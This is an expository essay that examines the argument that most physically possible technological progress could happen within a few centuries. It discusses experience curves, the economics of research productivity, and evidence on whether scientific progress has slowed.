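# Could Most of All Possible Technology Be Developed Within a Few Centuries?

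## The claim and the argument for it

Progress is front-loaded if a large share of it happens in a small, early part of a civilization's lifetime. Economists, philosophers and others discuss the idea that technology develops this way when they write about humanity's future over thousands or millions of years. The strong form of the claim is that people or their successors will achieve most of the physically possible improvement that remains in technology within the next few centuries. Later generations might live on an immense scale, but their technology would improve comparatively little over the million or billion years that might follow.

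The argument starts from a regularity in research. If each further step takes a constant multiple of all the research before it, the effort required soon becomes very large, and a civilization can take steps in quick succession only while its resources are multiplying. Resources close to home could multiply many times over, since humanity uses a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and the Earth intercepts a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. The next resources after that are around other stars, which take a very long time to reach.

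### Three weaker claims

The claim is easy to confuse with beliefs that many people already hold, such as that technology and the economy are now advancing fast by historical standards. Holden Karnofsky, in *The "most important century" blog post series*, describes the present as the fastest-growing time in history, with the world economy growing by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone now alive can remember. That may well be right, but the current speed doesn't show how much technology remains to be developed. If there were enough improvements left to make, the same pace could last a hundred thousand years, and this century would account for only a tiny share of the total.

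Karnofsky also holds that growth at this rate cannot go on indefinitely. But growth could end for many reasons, such as shrinking populations or governments coming to prefer stability, while nearly everything is still undiscovered. A civilization that kept roughly today's machines forever would have stopped growing, and it would be a counterexample to the strong claim.

Another belief is that physical limits exist. No signal can travel faster than light, and no engine can exceed the efficiency that thermodynamics permits. This doesn't mean that anyone will get near these limits, or get there soon; it could take a million years of work.

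### Terms

Cumulative research effort is all the research done up to a given date, and it can be measured in years of the world's present effort. Suppose that everything from the first stone tools until now adds up to a hundred such years. Another hundred years at today's level would double the total, and 900 years would multiply it by ten, which is one order of magnitude. The next order of magnitude would take 9,000 years at today's level, and the one after that 90,000.

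The same calculation shows how progress can be front-loaded. Suppose each tenfold increase in cumulative effort brings one equal step of progress, and research continues at today's level for a million years. Cumulative effort then rises about ten-thousandfold, which gives four steps. The first step takes 900 years, so a quarter of the progress comes in less than a thousandth of the time. If research effort instead grows steeply in the early centuries and then levels off, an even larger share of the progress comes early.

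A technological burst is a period of unusually fast progress with much slower change before and after it. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, William MacAskill (2019) mentions an argument that the long-run growth trend suggests the fastest growth ever will come fairly soon, followed by a slowdown. A burst need not include much of a civilization's total progress. Suppose a civilization makes ten advances in one century and then one per century for the next ten thousand centuries. Over that whole period, 99.9 per cent of its advances come after the burst.

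A civilization reaches technological maturity when its capabilities in nearly every field are close to the best that physical law allows. A lamp that turned nearly all its electricity into visible light, for example, would be close to that limit, since later engineers could change its shape or colour but could hardly make it more efficient.

### Where the argument comes from

The closest published argument is by Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term future and advises donors on reducing human extinction risk. In a May 2020 blog post, he asks whether a civilization that avoids catastrophe will generally advance to near the physical limits and spread through space, or get stuck on a permanent plateau. He has in mind a plateau where better technology would give the civilization access to more resources, but the research would require more resources than it has.

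Shulman extrapolates experience curves, which forecast a technology's cost from the total amount ever produced. The usual form is Wright's law, under which unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. All production in history equals only a few years or decades of production at today's rate, depending on the technology, so the total would grow enormously if people used all of the Earth's sunlight over a long future. That much experience should make robots, solar cells and rockets cheap enough for industry in space to be profitable. Shulman points out that the energy for a rocket launch costs a fraction of one per cent of the launch price, so the price could fall a hundredfold and still cover the energy. Industry in space then has access to the Sun's whole output, about two billion times what the Earth intercepts, and an economy of that size can pay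 for voyages to other stars.

Shulman cites living things as evidence that gains of this size are achievable, because anything an organism already does must be physically possible, even if no engineer yet knows how to copy it. Algae are in effect self-building solar collectors, and they recover the energy that went into their growth within hours or days, while the commercial solar panels of 2020 took months to years. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, a twentieth of the power of the leading AI chip of the time, yet their performance was roughly comparable on his lowest estimate of what the brain computes.

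Shulman counts some thirty orders of magnitude of scale beyond the Earth, including other stars and galaxies. He expects progress in almost every field to reach physical limits within that range, most often at the scale of the Earth or perhaps the solar system. He makes this point almost in passing, but the strong claim is based on it. If he is right, we would reach other stars too late for them to add much to technology.

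He gives no date, however. To illustrate how much a long future could add, he uses a million years at current production levels. He treats extra time and extra energy as two ways to increase total production, with time the worse of the two, partly because impatient investors discount distant returns. His answer about the plateau would hold even if the climb took a hundred thousand years. An earlier argument of his also looks a million years ahead. There he imagined that technology stood still while the whole world caught up with Sweden in income and research spending, population grew about eightfold, and better upbringing and reproductive technology raised productivity. World research would still grow more than a hundredfold. He was addressing people who accept that colonizing the galaxy is physically possible but think it will not happen "in a million years", rather than people who doubt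 that it will happen by 2400.

Shulman also acknowledges that the method is weak over such long periods. He calls the extrapolations heroic and warns of very large error bars, which grow with the length of the forecast. Learning rates (the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production) change over time. Greater production lowers cost, but lower cost also increases production, because a cheaper product sells more. A component that improves slowly can come to account for most of the total cost. Future wars could destroy technological knowledge, although he thinks that good records would protect the survivors against much of this loss. In the same month he discussed Gerard O'Neill, who predicted in *The High Frontier* (1976) that there would probably be a community in space within thirty years. O'Neill had radically underestimated launch costs.

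Another limitation is that Shulman's experience curves relate cost to the quantity of goods produced, while the argument relates progress to the quantity of research. The two quantities tend to rise together, since sales pay for research, but a firm can also make the same product for decades without trying to improve it. So the success of experience curves is only indirect evidence that research behaves as the argument requires.

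The words "few centuries" also appear in the comments under MacAskill's post, which argues against confidence in the hinge of history, the hypothesis that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. MacAskill finds it striking that people who care most about the far future so often believe this hypothesis. One commenter explained that such people notice that much of all technological advance came in the last few centuries and that "a large portion of the remainder" looks likely to come in the next few. The commenter cited physical laws, existence proofs from biology and the extrapolation of trends, the same grounds Shulman gave in 2020. But the commenter made the claim only in passing, while answering a different question, and gave no figures or derivation.

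In a long comment in that discussion, Shulman argues that the chance of an irreversible turning point, such as extinction or the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, should be spread over levels of technology more than over calendar years. This makes the speed of technological progress matter a great deal, but he does not say in the comment how many levels the next few centuries will bring. Neither the comment nor the 2020 post is a reason to attribute the strong claim to him.

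Another commenter under MacAskill's post gave a reason to expect rapid development. Output has grown by seven or eight orders of magnitude over human history, and the rate of growth has risen by three or four. If the growth rate rose another tenfold, output could grow by nine orders of magnitude in a single century, more than in all of history so far. This reasoning depends on that further acceleration, which is a large assumption.

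No publication seems to make this whole argument, so the version below combines several sources. The scale and the limits come from Shulman, the timing from the 2019 discussion, and the link between research and steps of progress from the economics of innovation.

### The argument in numbered premises

1. Each equal step of technological progress requires multiplying cumulative research effort by the same factor.
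2. The Earth and the solar system have the resources for a large part of all the multiplications still available.
3. Most technologies reach their physical limits within that range.
4. The expansion to the scale of the solar system takes centuries, not millennia.
5. Nothing stops the expansion on the way.

Therefore a large share, and perhaps most, of the technological progress that is still possible will happen within a few centuries.

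The conclusion needs premises 4 and 5 because only they supply the date. If the expansion took 20,000 years, or a collapse interrupted it for that long, the "few centuries" claim would be wrong. Progress could still be front-loaded relative to a lifetime of a billion years, and Shulman's optimism about the plateau could still be justified.

Premise 5 also shows why the claim has to be about possible progress. If humanity died out in 2300, all the progress it ever made would fall before 2300. A claim about actual progress would then be true regardless of research or energy, even though humanity had fallen short of what was possible. Shulman avoids this problem by asking only about civilizations that escape catastrophe, and one can likewise treat premise 5 as a condition. The conclusion is then conditional and implies nothing about how likely things are to go well.

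Given the timing, there are two ways to reach the conclusion. The first uses premises 1 and 2 to count steps. If every step takes the same multiple of past effort, and the solar system can support a large share of those multiples, then a large share of the steps happen there. This argument does not require any technology to have a limit. But it does not obviously establish "most", because on Shulman's figures the Sun accounts for about nine of the roughly thirty orders of magnitude beyond the Earth, and the rest depend on distant stars and galaxies. Someone who accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 3 should therefore claim only "a large share".

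The other way uses premise 3. If most technologies hit their limits before the solar system's resources run out, there would be little left to discover, so it hardly matters how many multiplications the rest of the universe would allow. Premise 3 thus strengthens "a large share" to "most", and it can replace premise 2. It is not enough by itself, because we can know that a limit exists without knowing how much research it takes to reach it. Shulman's estimate that the limits fall at the scale of the Earth or the Sun rests on the same sort of extrapolation as premise 1.

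Premise 1 can fail in two directions. Research might get harder faster than the premise allows, so that one step takes ten times all past effort, the next a hundred times and the next a thousand. Total progress would then be smaller, and the plateau that worries Shulman more likely, but an even larger share of the progress would come at the start. The less obvious possibility, that research is easier than the premise allows, is more dangerous for the argument. Suppose every step takes the same fixed amount of work. In the earlier example of a million years at constant effort, the first 900 years would then bring 0.09 per cent of the progress instead of a quarter. A vast civilization working for a billion years would make nearly all the discoveries, and the next few centuries would contribute very little. Premise 3 prevents this, because if technology has a ceiling, easier research only means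 that people reach it sooner.

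## How technology improves as research accumulates

Theodore Wright proposed Wright's law in 1936 for the cost of aeroplanes, and forecasters have since fitted it to many other products. Economists have found a similar relation by counting researchers instead of products. Both relations support Premise 1 of the argument, that each equal step of progress requires multiplying cumulative research effort by the same factor.

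### Wright's law

If *y* is the cost of one unit and *x* is the number of units ever produced, Wright's law is

y = B × x^(−b)

where *B* is the cost of the first unit and *b* is a positive constant that differs from product to product. When *x* doubles, *y* changes by a factor of 2^(−b), so

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Engineers use these formulas even for products that nobody sells yet. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) applies them to the magnets and lasers of future fusion plants.

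If the learning rate is 20 per cent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and *b* is about 0.32. If factories have made 1,000 machines and the latest one cost $100, the 2,000th will cost $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th about $51. At a steady 1,000 machines a year, these reductions take one, two and four years. To halve the cost, cumulative production must grow about 8.6-fold, or a little over three doublings, whatever the starting cost.

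Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log B − b × log x

which is a straight line. The number of times the cost has halved therefore rises with the logarithm of cumulative production: 8.6 times as much production brings one halving, 74 times as much brings two, and about 640 times as much brings three. If production is a fair stand-in for research effort, this is premise 1.

The result depends on counting every halving of cost as an equal step. Progress can also be measured by how many machines $1,000 will buy. That number rises from 10 to 12.5, 15.6 and then 19.5 as cumulative production doubles, so each doubling adds more than the one before. After a millionfold rise in cumulative production, $1,000 would buy about 850 machines, with just over half of the increase coming from the last tenfold rise and about 1 per cent from the first. By this measure, most of the progress comes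 late. Choosing between the two measures means deciding what to count as progress, which cost data cannot settle.

### How well the rule forecasts

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law against five other rules on 62 technologies, ranging from chemicals and energy to computer hardware and beer. They had yearly figures for cost and production, in series lasting from 10 to 39 years. Each rule forecasts cost from something different:

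- Moore's law, in a general form, uses only the passage of time, with cost falling by a constant percentage each year.
- Wright's law uses cumulative production.
- A lagged version of Wright's law leaves out the current year's production.
- Goddard's rule uses production in the current year, on the view that costs fall because of economies of scale.
- A rule from Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen combines current production with earlier cumulative production.
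- Nordhaus's rule combines time with cumulative production.

The researchers tested the rules by hindcasting. They picked a past year, fitted each rule to the data from before that year, forecast costs for later years and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. They dropped Nordhaus's rule because it fitted the past well but forecast badly, a sign of over-fitting. The other five rules produced 37,745 forecast errors to analyse.

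Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but by a small margin. Goddard's rule did significantly worse on short forecasts, and the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen rule did worse on long ones. Moore's law was also slightly worse on long forecasts, at the boundary of statistical significance. Technologies differed from one another about ten times as much as the rules did, so knowing the product helps a forecaster far more than choosing the right rule. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports a similarly small lead for Wright's law. Forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount, and few of them reach the longest horizons, where Wright's law looks somewhat better.

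Errors grow quickly with the length of the forecast. Nagy and colleagues measured each error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost, and found that the square root of the error starts at about 0.17 and rises by about 0.025 for each year ahead. With logarithms to base ten, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years, 2.8 after twenty and 7 after thirty. From data ending in 2009, they forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. If the same formula held for a century, the typical error would be a factor of more than ten million. Nobody has tested the formula over nearly that long, so this figure deserves little trust, but a forecaster with only the curve would know very little about what any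 one product will cost in a hundred years.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modeled the costs of 53 technologies as random walks with a downward drift. In this model, each year's unexpected change in cost shifts the starting point for the next year, so these changes accumulate. Forecast errors from many different technologies then follow one common distribution, so a forecaster can at least estimate how unreliable a forecast is likely to be.

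Sahal pointed out in 1979 why Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly. If cost falls exponentially at a rate *m* and cumulative production rises exponentially at a rate *g*, then cost is a power of production, with b = m/g, whatever causes the fall. Nagy and colleagues found that production had risen roughly exponentially for almost every technology they studied, and that the measured exponents were close to m/g. Their data therefore can't separate the effect of accumulated production from the effect of time. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) also treats the two laws as possibly compatible.

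Whether costs fall with time, as in Moore's law, or with cumulative production, as in Wright's law, hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, but it matters a great deal for premise 1. If costs halved every twenty years regardless of production, there would be 15 halvings in the next three centuries and 50,000 in a million years. Physical limits would end the process long before 50,000 halvings, but the argument would then depend on those limits, and premise 1 would not support it. Nagy and colleagues suspect that Moore's law would fall further behind Wright's law in accuracy over longer periods, because progress in information technology has sped up over the long run instead of keeping a constant yearly rate. That favours Wright's law, though only on evidence from one unusual group of technologies.

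### Fast and slow learners

When Shulman looked at the learning rates in the same data, he found that each doubling of production went with close to a halving of cost in information technology and with a much smaller reduction in energy. He puts most of the economy, including agriculture and the manufacture of ordinary goods, in the slower group. The consequences of such differences are large:

| Learning rate | Exponent *b* | Production multiple needed to halve cost | Cost of a $100 product after a thousandfold rise in cumulative production |
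|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 96 | $35 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 8.6 | $11 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 3.8 | $2.90 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2 | $0.10 |

A learning rate of 50 per cent is also a threshold for progress on a fixed yearly budget. As a product gets cheaper, the same budget buys more of it, so cumulative production rises faster. At a learning rate of exactly 50 per cent, cumulative production doubles at regular intervals, and at higher rates each doubling takes less time than the one before. At lower rates, progress slows down. With a 20 per cent learning rate, for example, each halving of cost multiplies the total time elapsed by about 4.3. Energy and manufacturing can therefore keep improving at a steady pace only if spending on them keeps growing. Spending on one product can't outgrow the whole economy for ever, so the argument needs an economy that expands by many orders of magnitude.

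Still, technologies that improve quickly and those that improve slowly seem to follow the same kind of curve. Nagy and colleagues stress that this holds in their data even for information technology, which improves unusually fast.

### The economists' version

Economists who study growth usually begin with researchers. A standard equation is

new ideas per year = δ × R^λ × A^φ

where *R* is the number of researchers, *A* is the existing stock of knowledge and δ is a constant. The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects further discovery. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries help researchers make new ones. If it is negative, the earlier discoveries have used up the easier ideas, and this outweighs any help they give.

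Premise 1 follows from this equation whenever φ is below 1. Set λ (lambda) equal to 1 for the moment, divide both sides by A^φ and add up over time. Leaving aside the small stock of knowledge at the start, the result is

A^(1−φ) = (1 − φ) × δ × E

where *E* is cumulative research effort. Knowledge is therefore proportional to effort raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.5, knowledge grows as the square of effort, so doubling effort quadruples knowledge. If φ is zero, doubling effort doubles knowledge, and if φ is −1, doubling knowledge takes four times the effort. The multiple differs between these cases, but within each case it stays the same from one doubling of knowledge to the next.

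The formula does not apply at φ = 1, where a fixed number of researchers raises knowledge by a constant percentage every year and each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. Paul Romer used this assumption in a 1990 model of growth, and it is the case that threatens the front-loading argument. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a φ below 1 instead, because the number of researchers in the United States had risen substantially while the rate of economic growth had not.

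The exponent λ describes how much less each researcher produces when many people work in parallel. Two teams may make the same discovery, or one team may have to wait for another's result. Economists call this "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas in a year. If λ is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce 41 per cent more ideas, and doubling the output takes four times as many people.

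When λ is below 1, cumulative effort is the sum of R^λ over the years, so research concentrated in a short period counts for less than the same amount spread over a longer one. A century with 10,000 times today's researchers contains as many researcher-years as a million years with today's number. The two add equally to effort if λ is 1, but if λ is 0.5, the century adds only a hundredth as much. Premise 1 still holds, since each doubling of knowledge takes the same multiple of effort measured this way. But a civilization that expands its research quickly gets fewer doublings of knowledge than it would if effort were proportional to researcher-years.

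### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known attempt to measure these effects is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each, so research productivity is a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The paper applied this method to the whole United States economy and to particular industries, products and firms, with measures of progress that included crop yields and life expectancy.

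In every area studied, research effort rose substantially and research productivity fell sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of this and related evidence from What's New Under the Sun, also concludes that each improvement requires more and more research across varied fields.

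The same figures give an estimate of φ. If research effort and knowledge both grow at steady rates, 1 − φ is roughly the growth rate of effort divided by the growth rate of knowledge. In the data of Bloom and colleagues, the number of researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density by about 35 per cent. That makes 1 − φ about 0.2, so density rises as the fifth power of cumulative effort, and doubling cumulative effort makes chips 32 times as dense. Ideas were getting harder to find in the sense that each percentage point of growth took more researchers, but the return on further effort was still very large.

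The whole economy looks much less favourable. Business spending on research in the United States has roughly tripled since 1977, or grown about 2.6 per cent a year. If productivity grew by 2 per cent a year over that period, 1 − φ would be about 1.3, and doubling cumulative effort would raise productivity by only about 70 per cent. This rough calculation suggests that the gain from a doubling depends greatly on whether one measures chips or the whole economy.

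This estimate of φ divides one steady growth rate by another, as Sahal's formula for *b* does. The data on researchers therefore have the same weakness as the data on production. They are good evidence that constant growth has required increasing effort, but they don't establish that a power law connects the two or that the exponent will stay the same.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They point out that this approach can fit any growth record perfectly if φ can vary between periods and sectors, whereas the equation has a single constant φ. They also question the assumption that ideas and output grow in step. If regulation or a lack of competition slowed growth, the usual method would count the slowdown as a decline in research productivity.

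To avoid this, they linked patents to Census Bureau records covering private firms across the United States, and used patents to count ideas separately from growth. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies had used, but even there, citations and "breakthrough" patents per dollar increased. They also estimated that doubling a firm's research spending went with about 20 per cent more patents in the early years and about 39 per cent more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth held fairly steady, but growth from other sources declined.

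These results are consistent with premise 1, because Bloom and colleagues measure the percentage by which each researcher raises the level of technology, while Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar. Suppose the world has a million ideas and a fixed group of researchers adds 10,000 a year, or 1 per cent. Later the stock reaches two million and the same group adds 12,000 a year. Each researcher now finds 20 per cent more ideas, but the stock grows by only 0.6 per cent a year. In the equation, this means φ is between 0 and 1, so existing knowledge makes new ideas easier to find, but not by enough to keep proportional growth constant.

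Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas, because firms keep many inventions secret and patents vary enormously in value. Fort and colleagues concede that other kinds of ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting harder to find. Their estimates of how patents respond to spending are also not causal. The study therefore gives reason to doubt strongly negative values of φ but leaves open whether φ is below 1.

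Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that research productivity falls temporarily when people move from production into research, because workers differ in how well suited they are to research. If so, part of the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured comes from expanding the research workforce, and φ may be closer to 1 than their figures imply. A φ closer to 1 would be a worse problem for the front-loading argument than a lower φ, which would mean that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

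### Objections to extrapolating the curves

Nagy and colleagues use cumulative production as a proxy for effort, but factories can produce more without learning anything. In their test, current production alone forecast costs nearly as well as cumulative production, which suggests that economies of scale explain much of the fall in costs. Attempts to apply the same rules to knowledge have given mixed results. *Technological knowledge progress* tested them on 66 developing and emerging economies from 1995 to 2017, and its estimates of how learning and scale affected progress had opposite signs. However, Bloom and colleagues measured research itself and also found that further progress took more and more of it, so Premise 1 should rest mainly on their evidence, with experience curves in support.

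It is also hard to decide whose production to count. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares models of solar costs in which every country learns from worldwide installations with models in which each learns only from its own. If a hundred countries with equal production learned nothing from one another, each one's production would be more than six doublings behind the world total. At a 20 per cent learning rate, its costs would be over four times as high as if they had shared everything. Keeping research secret has the same effect, because others cannot learn from it.

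Causation also runs both ways, since a cheaper product sells more. Suppose the cost of a product falls by 5 per cent a year for reasons unrelated to its makers' experience, and sales rise by 15 per cent a year as a result. The standard calculation would give b = 5/15, a learning rate of about 21 per cent, although nobody had learned anything from production. This doesn't matter for forecasting as long as the pattern continues. But it matters for premise 1, which implies that having far more energy and more researchers will cause a civilization to make more discoveries. Testing that requires cases where production changed for some outside reason, or at least did not grow exponentially, and Nagy and colleagues had too few of these. Bloom and colleagues' results have some of the same problem, since successful industries can afford more researchers.

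Learning rates also change, partly because different parts of a product improve at different speeds. For example, a $100 product might have $80 of parts whose cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling and $20 of parts whose cost falls by 2 per cent. The first doubling cuts the total cost by 16 per cent, but after ten doublings the slow parts make up about two-thirds of the cost, and the next doubling saves only 8 per cent. Engineers may find a substitute for the slow parts, but a forecaster can't count on it. Costs can also fall faster than predicted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of forecasting methods, describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which both the experts and the statistical models predicted slower cost reductions than occurred.

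A falling rate is less of a threat to the front-loading argument than a rising one, just as harder research is less of a threat than easier research. The historical data show both falls and rises in the rate and give little guidance about which would dominate over centuries.

Nagy and colleagues used all the data they could find, but a product needed at least ten consecutive years of cost and production figures in a consistent unit of measurement. Their data therefore leave out products that failed after three years and ideas that never reached the market. Some long-lived technologies also stop getting cheaper. For example, Nagy and colleagues did not expect the cost of electricity from coal to fall. These dead ends need not limit the final level of technology, because civilizations drop their failures and use whatever works best, but people still spend effort on them. Figures for the whole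 economy reflect that effort better because they include spending on research that led nowhere.

The hardest objection to answer is that Shulman extends the curves by about thirty orders of magnitude, while the data cover far fewer. Nagy and colleagues' solar series lasted 32 years, and solar production was doubling about every three years near the end. Had it doubled that fast throughout, cumulative production would have risen by only a little over three orders of magnitude. For a product that grows by 3 per cent a year, 39 years bring half an order of magnitude. Transistors have a much longer record, but their learning rate is among the highest ever measured.

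Defenders of the premise can reply that the exponent φ need not stay constant over that whole range. A fall in φ would not weaken the conclusion. Only a lasting rise to 1 or close to it would, because accumulated knowledge would then keep making research easier almost as fast as the remaining problems got harder. Bloom and colleagues' results are evidence against this for the past several decades, but no data set provides much evidence about what happens when cumulative effort is a million times as large.

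## Whether past progress has already slowed

People who say that progress has slowed may mean that the world makes fewer advances per year than it used to, or that each advance takes more research. The second can happen without the first. If the number of researchers doubles every sixteen years while the number of advances per year stays the same, each researcher achieves half as much, on average, after sixteen years. *Science is getting harder*, an essay on the Progress Forum, says it is unclear whether the yearly rate of technological advances has fallen, but clear that keeping up the pace takes more and more effort.

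Premise 1 implies this pattern whenever research grows by a steady percentage. Cumulative effort then multiplies by the same factor every few decades, so equal steps of progress come at equal intervals, and each takes more research than the one before. The front-loading argument therefore implies that progress per researcher will fall. If progress per year is also falling, there must be some further cause. Research effort may be growing more slowly, discoveries may be getting harder faster than the premise implies, or something outside research may be holding them back.

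### Huebner's count of inventions

Huebner (2005), in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, claimed that innovation per person peaked in the nineteenth century. Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, used Bunch and Hellemans's list of 8,583 important events in the history of science and technology. He kept the 7,198 events since the Dark Ages and divided each year's number by the world population. The highest ten-year average fell around 1845, and a smooth curve through the yearly figures peaked in 1873.

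Huebner reasoned that if technology had no limit, or a very distant one, the rate of innovation per person should keep rising exponentially, because inventors would have more and more to build on. With a limit, the rate should follow a bell curve, peaking about halfway to the limit and then falling towards zero. He adjusted the bell curve for population growth and found that it fitted the data better than an exponential. He then multiplied the curve by population and added up all the years, past and future, to estimate the total number of innovations there would ever be. On this estimate, the world had reached 85 per cent of the limit in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. He meant an economic limit, which he expected people to reach before the physical one. For example, a canal across the United States from the Atlantic to the Pacific is physically possible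 but would cost too much to dig.

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth, though population had grown by a larger proportion. His fitted curve implies a little over 20 innovations a year in 1873, about 40 around 1980 and about 34 in 2004. On that curve, innovations per person fell for roughly a century while the yearly total was still rising.

Adler (2005) collected reactions to Huebner's paper in the *New Scientist* article *Entering a dark age of innovation*. Ray Kurzweil, who expects technology to keep accelerating, dismissed the paper's list as arbitrary. Huebner had already argued in the paper that a subjective list is useful as long as its compilers apply the same criteria throughout. Applying the same criteria to recent decades is hard because an invention's importance can take a long time to become clear. Eric Drexler, known for his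 work on nanotechnology, preferred to track capabilities directly, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation, and noted that only some of these had improved exponentially.

John Smart, who studied technological change at a think tank, thought the list missed recent progress because much of it is out of sight. Designing and building a modern car takes a lot of computation, but nobody records each improvement in that computation as an invention. Huebner answered that anything historians of technology fail to notice is probably minor. This isn't very convincing, since a thousand minor improvements can halve the cost of a product without any of them appearing in a history book. Huebner argued more convincingly that the list overstates progress in recent decades, because it includes 37 separate events involving space shuttle missions, most of which reused existing technology.

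Population is also a poor stand-in for the number of people doing research. Much of the population growth was in poor countries that contributed few inventions, and Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, interpreted Huebner's result to mean that innovators were becoming a smaller share of humanity. Huebner checked for this by counting patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, a rate that peaked in 1916. According to Reason (2005), the rate had halved by 1985 but recovered to 75 per cent of its peak by 1999.

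Huebner also argued that dividing by population understates the decline, because other inputs grew faster than population. In the United States, education spending per head rose about sixfold, adjusted for inflation, between 1949 and 2001, while population less than doubled. His argument seems right for progress per unit of effort. The number of researchers has grown faster than population, so if the list is at all reliable, events per researcher fell further than events per person.

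His estimate of 85 per cent is much weaker than his evidence of a decline, because he compared only two possible curves. Premise 1 implies a third, in which progress per unit of effort keeps falling but total progress has no limit. Suppose every tenfold rise in cumulative effort brings a hundred inventions. Inventions per unit of effort then fall by 90 per cent from one tenfold rise to the next, but the total still grows without limit. A bell curve always has a finite total, so fitting one to the data will produce a limit even if none exists. Modis also expected a decline, but a slow one, and told Adler that about as much change lay ahead as behind.

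### Productivity, health and harvests

Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, surveyed many other measures. They objected to Huebner's division by population because an invention benefits more people in a more populous world, and dividing makes the achievement look smaller. They put the busiest decade in the underlying list in the 1960s. Some of the other figures they gathered are:

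| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of US total factor productivity | Well over 2% a year, 1919–1948 | Well below 1% a year after the 2008 financial crisis |
| Gain in US life expectancy at birth | 3.8 years per decade, 1900–1950 | 1.8 years per decade since 1950 |
| Time between generations of computer chips | Two years, up to about 2010 | Arguably four years since 2014 |
| Growth in the quantity of scientific publications | 2–3% a year between the mid-18th century and the world wars | 8–9% a year up to 2012 |

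The first three rows show less progress per year. The last row shows faster and faster growth, but it measures how much work scientists produce, which is closer to effort than to results.

Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that growth in labour, capital and land cannot explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technological progress. Its growth was only about 0.5 per cent a year from 1973 to 1995, then at times returned to 2 per cent for several years, so the decline has not been steady. Inventions can take decades to affect productivity, so the gains of 2018 might come from ideas of 2004 or even 1983. Some economists think the statistics miss the value of free internet services, but Cowen and Southwood cite an estimate of about $106 billion a year, which is well under 1 per cent of US output and far too little to explain the slowdown.

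Productivity can keep rising by the same absolute amount while its percentage growth falls, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a higher level. The slowdown in life expectancy is harder to explain this way, because Cowen and Southwood measured the gains in years, and these roughly halved.

Yields of the main crops were still rising by about 0.9 to 1.6 per cent a year, but on 24 to 39 per cent of the area growing them, yields had stagnated, collapsed or never improved. An OECD report describes a slowdown in US agricultural technology that extends beyond yields, and changes in climate or pests do not easily explain it.

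Cowen and Southwood concluded that scientific progress had slowed by most per-person measures, while total output and the number of people benefiting had kept rising quickly. Much of this total growth came from countries such as China adopting and adapting existing technology. That makes the world richer and adds potential researchers, but most of it doesn't bring technology closer to its physical limits, which is the kind of progress that matters for the argument.

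They also accepted the finding of Bloom and colleagues that research productivity has fallen, but doubted that it has fallen by as much as the 41-fold estimated for the US economy since the 1930s. Many people who count as researchers now spend much of their time on teaching or administration. The fastest progress may also be in fields too new to have a long record, such as research on social networks. Long-term comparisons therefore tend to cover older fields, where the easy discoveries may already be gone.

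### Disruptive papers and patents

Citations offer a way to look for a slowdown across the whole of science. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, a preprint of their 2023 article in *Nature*, used them to measure whether new work replaces older work or builds on it. Their measure, the CD index, is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, *B* is the number that cite both, and *R* is the number that cite only the references. The researchers counted citations over the following five years. If eight papers fall in the first group, two in the second and ten in the third, the score is 6/20, or 0.3. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the new work and ignore what came before it, while a score near −1 means that they cite the two together. Watson and Crick's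 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. Another Nobel-winning paper, in which Kohn and Sham used established theorems to calculate the structure of electrons, scores −0.22.

Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Patent scores fell similarly from 1980 to 2010. But the number of highly disruptive papers and patents per year stayed nearly constant while the total number published grew enormously. If each highly disruptive work counts as a step of progress, this pattern is what we would expect if premise 1 is true and effort is growing.

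Park and colleagues doubted that a shortage of easy discoveries was the cause, because different fields would be unlikely to run out of them at about the same time. They suspected that researchers were drawing on too narrow a range of earlier work, a habit that people might be able to change.

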